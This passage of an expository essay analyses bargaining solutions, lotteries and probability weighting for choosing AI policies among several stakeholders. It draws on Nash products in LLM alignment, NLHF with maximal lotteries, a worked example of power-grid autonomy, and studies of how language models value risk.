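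It also matters whether the coin toss is treated as coming before or after other people's behaviour is settled. When nobody can put probabilities on that behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues want the verifier to check the specification against every behaviour in a range. Suppose policy A is certain to fail if other drivers are aggressive, policy B is certain to fail if they are timid, and neither fails otherwise. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives a one-half chance of failure in either case, as with Raiffa's coin. A verifier that checks the lottery as a whole will therefore rate it safer than either policy, but a stakeholder who treats the toss as coming first will not, because whichever policy is chosen could still face its worst case.

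### One draw at the start

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers parties who build a system together, such as a household robot or a shared security system, and choose its policy in advance. The system may randomly draw one of several policies before it starts and then follow that policy throughout. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) explains that the system could do this by storing a random number before it receives any input and using that number to choose its policy "once and for all".

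Each party values the draw by its expected utility. The feasible set is therefore convex, and every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. If the parties share the same beliefs about the world, the weights stay fixed. The main theorem says that if their beliefs differ, an efficient policy must change the weights as the system learns. With initial weights w₁ and w₂, the weights after a series of observations are proportional to

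w₁ · P₁(observations) and w₂ · P₂(observations),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the parties' beliefs gave to those observations, given what the system had done. The party that predicted better gains influence.

In Critch and Russell's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. A robot that starts with equal weights changes them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob when it sees a red cake. The weighted sum of their values is then 27 if Alice gets everything, 20 if the cake is split and 3 if Bob gets everything. A robot with fixed weights cannot give both parties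 an expected 27.

Small differences in belief can have large effects over time. Suppose that on each of ten days, the first party gives the observation that occurs a probability of 60% and the second gives it 40%. The first party's weight relative to the second's rises by a factor of 1.5 each day, so if they started with equal weights, the first party ends with about 98% of the total. Both parties agreed to this because each expected to gain.

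The proof uses an imaginary coin that decides whose beliefs are true and whose utility counts. A policy is efficient exactly when it is optimal for the single problem this coin defines. Bayes' rule then updates the coin's probabilities in the same way that the weights change. The imaginary coin is separate from the real draw between policies at the start.

The argument assumes expected utility in two places. First, varying the weights can produce every efficient policy only if the parties value the real draw linearly. For the pessimists in the running example, no choice of weights selects C. Second, the theorem uses backward induction, which at each step ignores what would have happened after other observations. A party like Machina's mother, who still takes account of chances that have passed, does not evaluate policies this way.

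In the cake example, suppose that Alice and Bob are each only 80% sure of the colour. Under expected utility, the bet is worth 24 to each of them, which is more than the 20 they would get from splitting the cake. If they instead have the weighting function w(p) = p², the bet is worth only 0.64 × 30 = 19.2, so both would rather split the cake, but a robot that follows the theorem would still carry out the bet.

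The theorem also does not determine the initial weights. Critch points out that a policy that serves only the first party is efficient, but nobody would expect two nations to agree on it. Even the right weights may not determine a single agreement, as with the tie between A, B and their draws in the running example. Critch suggests adjusting the utilities slightly so that the frontier is curved and each set of weights corresponds to one point. He also warns that the parties may misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do without an agreement.

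A party that loses an implicit bet has the same motive to renegotiate as the loser of a coin toss. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their proposal helps only if the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. That willingness is harder to ensure when the weights shift gradually, since the losing party can see its influence shrinking while it still has some left.

### Averaging before or after the utility function

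In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to obtain a high return, the total reward over a run. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate return for each objective or stakeholder and combines them with a formula called a utility function. The system may randomise its behaviour, so its returns can differ from one run to the next. We can apply the formula to the average returns ("scalarised expected returns") or apply it to each run's returns and average the results ("expected scalarised returns"). The two agree when the formula is a weighted sum, but can differ when it is a product.

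The difference appears in the running example when the formula multiplies the two parties' returns and we compare the compromise C with an even draw between A and B.

| Policy | Product of the average returns | Average of the products |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A or policy B | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Compromise C | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Even draw between A and B | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20 |

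Multiplying the averages gives the Nash product for expected-utility parties, and it selects the draw. Averaging the products selects C, because the draw always ends in either A or B, and both are unequal. Under this second method, a draw can never score higher than the better of its two results, which fits Harsanyi's view that a group gains nothing from randomising.

For two pessimists with w(p) = p², averaging the products happens to give the right answer in this case, but multiplying the averages does not, because the algorithm records a value of 0.6 for each party when each would say 0.4. The error is less serious if the system makes a fresh draw every day and the parties care about their totals, because over a year each party can be fairly sure of getting close to 0.6 a day.

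### Nash products in the training of language models

Researchers have recently used products like these to train language models and related systems for several groups. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends putting Nash or egalitarian welfare directly into the reward model to make results more equal between groups. *Projection Optimization* (2025) considers user groups that want different combinations of objectives, such as safety and helpfulness, and warns that some ways of combining objectives can favour one at the expense of another.

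*Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) is the closest match to Nash's problem. It studies a system that learns from its users' comparisons between pairs of options. The system's policy is a lottery over options. Each user's utility is the expected score under that lottery, and the system maximises the product of these utilities. In the running example, it would therefore choose the even draw whether the parties are pessimists or expected-utility maximisers.

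*TriAlign* (2026) trains a language model on the product of the returns of different social groups, so that it does not favour the majority. In practice it maximises the sum of log(Rᵢ + ε), where Rᵢ is the return of group i and ε is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If one group has a return of 1 and another has 0.2, a small improvement for the worse-off group counts about five times as much as the same improvement for the other.

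The product also depends on where each scale has its zero, because zero serves as the disagreement point. If the only options in the running example are the three definite policies, C has the largest product. If we add 0.3 to every return, A wins with a product of 0.65 to C's 0.64. Adding a tiny ε does not change the winner. But reward models have no natural zero, and developers have to decide what a group would get without an agreement.

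Some methods use bargaining formulas without any bargaining between people. *GTAlign* (2025) multiplies the user's welfare by the language model's "welfare", which depends on answer quality, cost and a score for the model's reasoning. Higher products were associated with higher user ratings. If training averages this product over answers, it rewards answers that are good for both sides and gives no credit for alternating between answers that each favour one side. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a version of Nash bargaining in which the parties are training objectives. At each step, the algorithm chooses weights so that each objective's improvement is inversely proportional to its weight. Attitudes to lotteries are irrelevant here because the algorithm combines the changes to the model that would improve each objective, rather than drawing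 lots between them.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Other methods use people's choices between pairs of answers and don't need their utilities. In the standard one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a single reward model to the choices and train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. In effect, this adds up how often people choose each answer over the others, much like the Borda count in elections.

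Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) show the weakness of RLHF in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* with an example of five people choosing a colour. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Across all five people's pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF favours red even though a majority prefers blue to both other colours. If green were not an option, blue would win by 3 to 2.

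They recommend maximal lotteries instead, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn developed. For each pair of options, the margin is the number of people who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against any other lottery is at least zero. An option that beats all others by majority gets a probability of 1, so the rule chooses blue. If three people's preferences form a cycle, where red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red by two votes to one each time, the rule gives each colour a probability of one third.

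Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) approximates this rule. The name refers to Nash's idea of equilibrium in games, not to his bargaining solution. In NLHF, two copies of a model compete to produce the answer that a preference model favours. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that the equilibrium policy has a win rate of one half against any other model that gives a single answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, in a summarising task, one early version won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with RLHF. The drawback is that training has to solve a problem in which one policy maximises what the other minimises.

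The system randomises over answers, separately for each question. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility the users can lose because the method sees only comparisons. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

so a larger β means more consistent choices. The distortion of a method is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility it achieves, in the worst case. With many comparisons and no limit on how far training may change the model, the distortion of maximal lotteries is

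(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

No method can guarantee less distortion than NLHF if each user makes only one comparison. For β = 5, NLHF's distortion is at most about 2.5, so the users get at least 39% of the highest possible average utility. NLHF keeps essentially the same guarantee when training has to stay close to the original model. Under that constraint, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β or have no limit.

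Gölz and colleagues value a lottery over answers at its average utility. This is reasonable for a chatbot, since a person who asks hundreds of questions gets hundreds of draws. It is less reasonable if developers use the method to choose one policy for everyone. Suppose that half of the users share the first party's preferences in the running example, half share the second party's, and β = 5. The first group picks A over C 92% of the time, because it gains 0.5. The second group picks C over A 82% of the time, because it gains only 0.3. A therefore beats C in 55% of comparisons, and so does B. A and B tie, so every draw between them is maximal, and C has zero probability. Pessimists with w(p) = p² would all prefer C to an even draw between A and B.

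The method also protects minorities less than bargaining does, because in a bargain between two groups the minority could refuse to sign. If people always choose the option they prefer and 51% of them share the first party's preferences, A beats both B and C, so the maximal lottery is A for certain and the other 49% get 0.2.

Brodkey and Tamez (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the guarantee for average utility does not extend to subgroups of users. Systems that know something about each user can give different people different lotteries. If the groups do not overlap, developers can solve a separate problem for each, but a user who belongs to several groups can receive only one lottery. Brodkey and Tamez therefore look for a policy that meets the guarantee for all the overlapping groups at once.

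### Parties for whom maximal lotteries fit

Maximal lotteries suit people who compare lotteries in a particular way. Brandt (2026), in *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility*, places these people within a broader theory by Fishburn, which drops both independence and transitivity. A function φ(x, y) measures how strongly a person prefers x to y. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). The person prefers lottery p to lottery q if

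Σ p(x) · q(y) · φ(x, y) > 0,

where the sum covers every pair of outcomes. The expression is linear in each lottery separately, so the technical name is skew-symmetric bilinear preferences. Fishburn showed that a preference has this form exactly when it is continuous, convex and satisfies a symmetry condition on mixtures.

If φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), the person maximises expected utility. If φ takes only the values 1, 0 and −1, the person has pairwise-comparison preferences and chooses the lottery that is more likely to give the better result when both are drawn independently. Such a person ignores how much better one result is than another.

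People with skew-symmetric bilinear preferences are mixture-neutral between any two equally good lotteries. The comparison of p with itself gives zero, and so does the comparison of p with an equally good q, so the comparison of p with any mixture of the two also gives zero. But their preferences can form cycles. In Brandt's example, a person ranks four outcomes a, b, c and d from best to worst and compares three lotteries:

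- p gives c for certain;
- q gives a with probability 2/5 and d with probability 3/5;
- r gives b with probability 3/5 and d with probability 2/5.

With pairwise-comparison preferences, the person prefers lottery p to q because c beats d 60% of the time. They prefer q to r because q gives the better result 40% of the time and the worse one 36% of the time. But they also prefer r to p, because b beats c 60% of the time, so their preferences form a cycle. A best lottery still exists whenever the person chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set.

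In the running example, two parties like this would gain nothing from tossing a coin between A and B instead of choosing C. The first party ranks A above C and C above B, so the toss gives it a better result than C half the time and a worse one half the time, which leaves it indifferent. The second party ranks the policies in the opposite order, so it is indifferent too, and any change in the odds that helps one party hurts the other. The ordinal Nash solution doesn't narrow the choice either. Each party will press for a policy it prefers only if the chance of success is above one half, and the other will resist at exactly those odds, so all three policies survive every objection.

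The theory's results are clearer with more people. Kenneth Arrow proved that no reasonable rule can combine individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking if the social ranking of any two options may depend only on how people rank those two. Similar impossibility results hold for lotteries when people may have any expected-utility preferences. Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt found an exception within Fishburn's theory. With at least five options and a sufficiently rich range of possible preferences, a rule that treats people equally, is efficient and meets Arrow's condition can exist only if everyone has pairwise-comparison preferences. The rule must then add up the individual φ functions, and its best lotteries are the maximal lotteries.

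This theorem also indicates when maximal lotteries are the wrong choice. Suppose three parties each value their own favourite policy at 1, the other two parties' favourites at 0.1 and a compromise at 0.3. The compromise beats each favourite by two votes to one, so it is the only maximal lottery. But if the parties maximise expected utility, each values an equal draw among the three favourites at (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4, so all three would prefer the draw to the compromise. Parties with pairwise-comparison preferences would all prefer the compromise, because it gives them a better result than the draw two thirds of the time. Pessimists with w(p) = p² would also prefer the compromise, since they value the draw at 0.2. A developer who collects only pairwise choices between definite policies cannot tell which of these kinds of preferences the parties have.

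Another advantage of maximal lotteries, according to Brandt, is that nobody with pairwise-comparison preferences can gain by abstaining. By contrast, when there are at least four options and twelve voters, any rule that always picks a definite outcome and respects majority winners will sometimes reward people for abstaining. Misreporting is harder to prevent. In most cases with four or more options, no efficient rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike can stop people with these preferences from gaining by it.

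### Moral theories as parties

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct can treat the theories as parties to a negotiation over what to do. If the model uses Nash's solution and adds lotteries to the feasible set, the utility each theory assigns to a lottery must equal the probability-weighted average of the utilities it assigns to the outcomes. A utilitarian theory easily meets this condition. A theory that includes Diamond's view of fairness may value the lottery above that average, and one that includes a right not to be exposed to risk may rule it out. Other theories only divide acts into permitted and forbidden, and provide no utility scale.

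A moral theory's attitude to lotteries is part of its content, so we cannot dismiss it as a mistake about probabilities. Anyone who assumes expected utility for every theory therefore takes a side in the dispute between Diamond and Harsanyi. The assumption matters less when the decision is about money or time, because a person can divide them between two causes instead of picking one at random.

### Cooperation between distant agents

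*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies bargaining theory to agents who can never communicate. A very large universe may contain many agents who reason alike but have different goals. If one of them decides to help with the others' goals, this is evidence that the others will do the same. Because they cannot negotiate, each agent has to work out the same compromise alone, and Treutlein argues that the Nash solution could be a natural choice. The agents can either divide their resources between goals or randomise independently over actions.

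Treutlein shows that the agents reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities. As in Critch and Russell's model, this result requires a convex feasible set. Agents randomising independently is less of a problem here than in the running example, because the model adds up the contributions of many agents. If a million agents each toss a coin to decide which of two goals to pursue, almost exactly half will pursue each. An agent that cares about the total therefore faces little risk from the coin tosses, even if it is a pessimist.

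A more important uncertainty is how many agents have each goal. Suppose that there are two types of agent, that a share q of all agents are of the other type, and that returns to resources follow a square root. If every agent gives a share x of its resources to the other type's goal, each type's average utility is

(1 − q) · √(1 − x) + q · √x.

If an agent thinks q is ½, the best compromise is an even division, which raises its utility from 0.50 to 0.71. If it thinks q is ¼, the best symmetric compromise gives the other type only 10% of the resources and raises its utility from 0.75 to 0.79. Treutlein finds that with square-root returns, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of the belief in the other type.

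Nobody has good evidence about q, so ambiguity aversion seems more relevant here than pessimism about known odds. Suppose an agent thinks q could be anything from 0 to ½ and judges each plan by its worst case. Going alone is worth 0.50 to it, and an even division is worth 0.71 whatever q is. This agent has more reason to cooperate than an expected-utility agent who puts q at ¼, because an even division protects it if few others share its goal.

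## Choosing an AI policy when the parties dislike lotteries

Nobody who chooses an AI policy can avoid lotteries. Even a single fixed policy may turn out well or badly depending on events that nobody controls, so it already gives a probability distribution over results. A party that refuses to choose between two policies by lot avoids only the randomness that the draw would add, and it can end up with a higher risk of disaster than the draw would have carried.

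### One choice worked in full

Suppose that an electricity company and a consumers' association must agree on how much an AI system may do by itself when it runs a power grid. They have three options:

- Under the cautious policy, an engineer approves every action.
- Under the permissive policy, the system acts alone. This saves the most money, but it has a 1% chance of causing a long blackout.
- Under the compromise, the system handles routine tasks alone and asks an engineer about the rest.

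To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that only the permissive policy can cause a blackout. If the parties don't agree, the grid runs as it does today, and both utilities are 0. The cautious policy gives the company a utility of 0.20 and the association 0.80, and the compromise gives each 0.50. The permissive policy gives the company 1.11 and the association 0.40 if there is no blackout. A blackout gives each a utility of −10, which already includes any extra dislike of losses.

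For expected-utility parties, the permissive policy is worth 0.99 × 1.11 − 0.01 × 10 = 1.00 to the company and 0.99 × 0.40 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.30 to the association. The frontier is the straight line formed by draws between the cautious and permissive policies. The compromise lies below this line, since an even draw between those two policies gives (0.60, 0.55). The Nash product is largest when the permissive policy has a 67% chance. The parties then get (0.73, 0.46), and the chance of a blackout is 0.67%.

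### When 1% counts as 4%

Tversky and Kahneman used the same weighting formula for losses as for gains, but the median parameter was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. A 1% chance of a loss therefore has a weight of 0.040. The next table applies this weight to the blackout and leaves the gains at their true probabilities.

| Agreement | Expected utility | Nash product | With weighted losses | Nash product |
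|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.16 | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.16 |
| Compromise | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.25 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.25 |
| Permissive policy | (1.00, 0.30) | 0.30 | (0.70, 0.00) | 0.00 |
| Even draw, cautious or permissive | (0.60, 0.55) | 0.33 | (0.40, 0.35) | 0.14 |
| 67% permissive, otherwise cautious | (0.73, 0.46) | 0.34 | (0.50, 0.23) | 0.11 |

The association now finds the permissive policy no better than today's grid, and both parties prefer the compromise to an even draw. The draw halves the chance of a blackout from 1% to 0.5%, but the weight on a blackout falls only from 4.0% to 2.5%, because the weighting function is steepest near zero.

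We can also rule out every other lottery. The parties' utilities add up to 1 under both the cautious policy and the compromise. Giving the permissive policy a chance q adds about 0.49q to this sum through its gains and subtracts at least 0.79q through the weighted losses. So no lottery has a sum above 1, and the compromise has the largest Nash product that a sum of 1 allows. If the parties also underweight likely gains, as the full theory implies, the utilities from the even draw fall further, to (0.32, 0.29).

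### How much depends on the estimates

If we vary the parameter in the weighting function, the choice changes when a 1% chance is weighted as about 2.2%. Below that, the parties choose a draw that gives the permissive policy at least a 50% chance. Above it, they choose the compromise, and that chance jumps to zero.

The other inputs matter as much. With the standard weighting, the parties would return to a draw if the blackout were about half as bad, at −5, or if engineers cut its chance below about 0.4%. Expected-utility parties would drop the permissive policy only if the blackout were worse than about −25 or its chance were above about 2.4%.

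Tversky and Kahneman's formula is least reliable exactly where this choice needs it. They describe it as a reasonable approximation for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and they warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them. Parties who ignored the 1% altogether would agree to an 89% chance of the permissive policy. Prelec's function, which *Goal-Oriented Semantic Resource Allocation with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (2025) calls probably the most widely used, is

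w(p) = exp(−γ(−ln p)^θ).

With γ = 1, a 1% chance counts as 6.7% if θ is 0.65, which leads to the compromise, and as 1.9% if θ is 0.9, which leads to a draw. Nobody should settle a real policy of this kind using a parameter from experiments with small sums of money.

### A procedural cost points the other way

Now suppose that both parties maximise expected utility, but each loses an amount of utility, c, when lots are drawn. If c is above about 0.04 for both, every draw has a smaller Nash product than the best definite policy, which is the permissive one. Its product is 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the compromise.

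The dislike of a draw therefore raises the chance of a blackout from 0.67% to 1% and lowers the association's utility from 0.46 to 0.30. Overweighting the blackout removed the risk instead, so a mediator who hears only that the parties "don't like gambling" can't tell which policy suits them.

### Ruling out draws

A designer could forbid draws and apply one of the solutions for non-convex feasible sets. This is easy to explain, and no loser can demand a new draw. But the policy then depends heavily on which solution the designer chooses. For expected-utility parties, the permissive policy has the largest Nash product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky idea favours the compromise, which gives the company 50% of its largest possible gain and the association 63%, whereas the permissive policy gives the association only 37%.

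If the designer picks the compromise, expected-utility parties also lose an even draw that both would have liked better.

### A floor for every party

Another option is to allow draws only between policies that give each party some minimum. A minimum of 0.30 leaves only the compromise, because the cautious policy gives the company 0.20 and the permissive policy gives the association slightly less than 0.30.

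A slightly lower floor of 0.25 still excludes the cautious policy but allows the permissive one. Expected-utility parties would then choose a lottery with a 72% chance of the permissive policy and a 28% chance of the compromise, for utilities of (0.86, 0.35). The association does worse than it would with no floor, because the floor excludes the association's favourite policy.

A designer must also decide what the floor applies to. These floors apply to the expected utility of each policy. A floor on every possible result would exclude the permissive policy because of the blackout, but it would also exclude nearly every other policy, since in practice nearly all of them have some small chance of a terrible result. A designer could instead limit the probability of severe harm. A limit of 0.5% for each policy in the draw would exclude the permissive policy, however the parties weight the risk.

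### Consent to the draw itself

The designer could instead ask, as a separate question, whether each party consents to the draw. The answers depend on what happens if someone refuses. If the parties would then choose the definite policy with the largest Nash product, which is the permissive one, the company should refuse a 67% draw, since the permissive policy gives it 1.00 and the draw gives it 0.73. If refusal leads to the compromise, the association should refuse, since the compromise gives it 0.50 and the draw gives it 0.46.

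The compromise is still the more useful fallback, because some draws are better than it for both parties. With the compromise as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the permissive policy a 49% chance, and the parties' utilities are (0.59, 0.56). Each party can refuse this draw without ending up with nothing, so its consent means more. Parties who overweight the blackout, or who have a large enough procedural cost, will refuse and get the compromise, so the designer doesn't have to measure either attitude. The households that would lose power in the blackout have still not consented, unless the association can properly speak for them.

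### Correcting the weights or respecting them

If a party treats a 1% risk as 4%, a designer could still calculate with 1%. The case for doing so is strongest if the extra weight comes from misperception. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) explains weighting by the way people encode probabilities, with more precision near 0 and 1 than in the middle. On this account, the association doesn't want to give the blackout four times its probability and would welcome a mediator's correction. Its members will also experience blackouts at their true frequency, however they weigh the risk beforehand.

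*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) proposes correcting for probability weighting by passing a predicted probability through the inverse of the weighting function before showing it to people, so that they perceive the accurate figure. To make a 1% chance of loss feel like 1%, a mediator would have to tell the parties that it was about 0.13%. In a negotiation, this would be deceptive and would undermine any consent the parties gave.

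The argument for respecting the weights is that a party may understand the figure and still want more protection from disaster than expected utility allows. Designers can apply the weights with the method in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025), which evaluates a system's sequences of decisions by weighted probabilities instead of averages.

A party may also distrust the estimate. Suppose the association thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the engineers are badly wrong and the true risk is 31%. Its overall probability of a blackout is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 31% = 4%. The association maximises expected utility using its own probability, so changing that probability to 1% would replace its judgement with the engineers' rather than correct an error.

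A mediator can partly separate these cases by explaining the estimate, showing the association what it implies at 1% and at 4%, and asking again. If the association then endorses the calculation at 1%, the mediator should use it. If not, overruling the association would replace a compromise it values at 0.50 with a draw it values at 0.23, and it would have good reason to reopen the agreement.

### Asking about attitudes to risk

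The most useful questions are close to the actual decision. For example, a mediator can ask the company for the highest blackout risk at which it would still prefer the permissive policy to the compromise. If a blackout is valued at −10, an expected-utility company would answer 5.5%, and one with the standard loss weighting would answer 1.8%.

The mediator needs to ask about more than one probability, because an expected-utility company that rated a blackout at −32 would also answer 1.8%. The two companies would still value draws differently. Halving the chance of a blackout halves the expected harm for the expected-utility company, but reduces the weight the other company gives the blackout by only about a third.

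The mediator can test whether a party dislikes the lottery procedure itself by describing two situations with the same odds and the same policies. In one, the parties toss a coin to choose the policy. In the other, an event that nobody arranged determines which policy is practicable. A party that minds only the coin toss dislikes the procedure, and the mediator can measure this dislike by how much more the party would give up to avoid the coin toss than to avoid the other situation.

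The answers will be noisy. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates came from 25 graduate students, and the correlation across students between their prices for the same lottery in successive sessions averaged only 0.55. Noise can also look like a departure from expected utility. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) examines the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a safer lottery to a riskier one but switch when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. It reports that 78% of 143 studies testing expected utility found evidence consistent with this effect. But the usual test, which uses pairs of choices, is biased against expected utility when people choose partly at random. A study that compared people's valuations instead found little support for the effect in aggregate. A mediator should therefore repeat the important questions and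 combine choices with valuations before concluding that a party weights probabilities.

### Overstating an aversion

Parties who know how the mediator will use their answers have a reason to misstate them. Suppose both maximise expected utility, and the association claims a blackout is worth −30 to it instead of −10. This has the same effect on the mediator's calculation as claiming that a 1% chance counts as 3%. The permissive policy's chance in the Nash solution falls from 67% to 44%. The association's true utility rises from 0.46 to 0.58, while the company's falls from 0.73 to 0.55.

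The association can exaggerate too much. If it claims −40, the compromise has a larger Nash product than any draw, and the association gets only 0.50. It has to know the company's utilities fairly well to exaggerate by the right amount.

A party can gain even more by falsely claiming to dislike draws. If a refused draw leads to the definite policy with the largest Nash product, the company can claim a procedural cost of slightly more than 0.10 and get the permissive policy, worth 1.00 to it. The association would only hurt itself by making the same claim. If instead the compromise is the fallback and the 49% draw is the offer, a party that blocks the draw ends up worse off, though each can still improve its odds by exaggerating its dislike of draws a little.

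Parties who bargain through AI agents have another way to misreport their attitudes to risk. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards two chosen attitudes, one almost risk-neutral and one more risk-averse. After training, the model's choices between investments closely matched each target. A party could likewise train its agent to be more risk-averse than the party is, and the agent would then answer every question consistently. Consistency checks, which catch careless human exaggeration, would do little to detect this.

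### What the public accepts from AI developers

Surveys suggest that many people would reject the permissive policy if it carried a risk of catastrophe. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes his team's survey of 933 Australians. Half would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk from AI in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives. Eighty per cent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

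These answers don't show that people overweight small probabilities. A party that maximises expected utility would also refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe if the catastrophe were more than 99 times as bad as the benefits are good, which is plausible for a large enough catastrophe. Some respondents may have objected to others imposing the risk on them, whatever its size.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely American voters, suggests a preference for a policy between the extremes. Given a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful AI, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. Given a choice between the ban and mandatory safety standards, 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban. In a separate question, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The institute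 campaigns on AI policy and recruited respondents from online panels. The choices between two options are better evidence than the separate question, because respondents tend to agree with statements of this kind.

People who work on AI often discuss much higher figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that researchers may use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for deep uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane or a drug. If the researchers mean it that way, a negotiator shouldn't treat their 10% as a measured frequency when calculating.

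Published estimates also depend on what counts as a disaster:

- In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median for forecasters with strong track records was 70%.
- Experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if current practices continue. Their examples of catastrophe included over a million deaths, but also over $100 billion in damage.

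None of these numbers can replace the 1% in the worked example, because that figure must be the risk of one policy for one system. If the parties disagree about it, they face unknown odds, and the attitudes to ambiguity described earlier also matter.

Concern about catastrophe may be weaker than the surveys suggest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk mobilised them least, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. People may refuse a small risk of catastrophe when asked about it but otherwise give it little thought, which fits Tversky and Kahneman's warning that people can give small probabilities too much weight or none. None of these surveys asked whether people would accept an agreed lottery between two AI policies, which would bear more directly on bargaining.

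### How language models value lotteries

Language models already negotiate for people in some settings, so how they treat risk could affect an agreement. The most direct test of Nash's assumption is in *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025). They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They then compared the utility of a lottery with the average utility of its possible results, which are equal under Nash's linearity property. The gap was smaller in more capable models, including for events whose odds the models had to infer, such as the result of an election. A smaller average gap doesn't prove that the property holds exactly, and the average could hide errors at very small probabilities.

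In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on the four axioms of expected utility. Models obeyed the axioms more often when they reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers then studied one small model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. It weighted the probabilities of gains almost linearly and switched from a sure amount to a gamble close to the point where the gamble's average payoff equalled the sure amount. But it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, much like Ellsberg's subjects. Its attitude to risk was also easy to change. For example, it almost never gambled when a prompt asked it to act out fear.

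*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models with human participants and found a similar divide. Reasoning models came close to choosing by expected payoff, while conversational models' choices changed with the order and framing of the options.

Other tests found more human-like patterns:

- *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found patterns from prospect theory in five models, but they depended on how the scenario was worded.
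- *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated almost linear weighting for gains in a Qwen model, but a weighting parameter of 0.80 for losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, a 1% loss would then count as about 2.5%, just enough to tip the worked choice to the compromise.
- In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), versions of prospect theory gave the best fit for eight of nine models. Most models took the sure option when a gamble had the same average, but their loss aversion was weak and inconsistent, with estimates from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 for people.

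The models also differ from each other. All 12 that Buchanan and Foster tested were risk-averse, but the most averse had almost four times the estimated risk aversion of the least. Adding a clearly inferior third investment often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The risk-aversion estimates assume a form of expected utility, so we can't use them to test whether the models weight probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating such tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that a model has a stable utility function.

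It is also unclear whether a model's choices reflect anything it wants. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of further choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's essay, translation or other work won a competition. Independent judges preferred the work written for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. A direct request for more effort raised the figure to 77%.

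For a party with an AI agent, the more practical danger is that the agent applies its own attitude to risk. In the worked example, an agent that maximises expected utility would accept a lottery with a 67% chance of the permissive policy, which has an expected utility of 0.73 for the company and 0.46 for the association. If both parties overweight the blackout, the company values this lottery at 0.50, about the same as the compromise, and the association values it at 0.23, less than half what the compromise would have given it. Each party should therefore tell its agent how to treat small chances of severe loss and whether it may agree to a lottery, and check the agent's answers on a few test cases before the talks begin.
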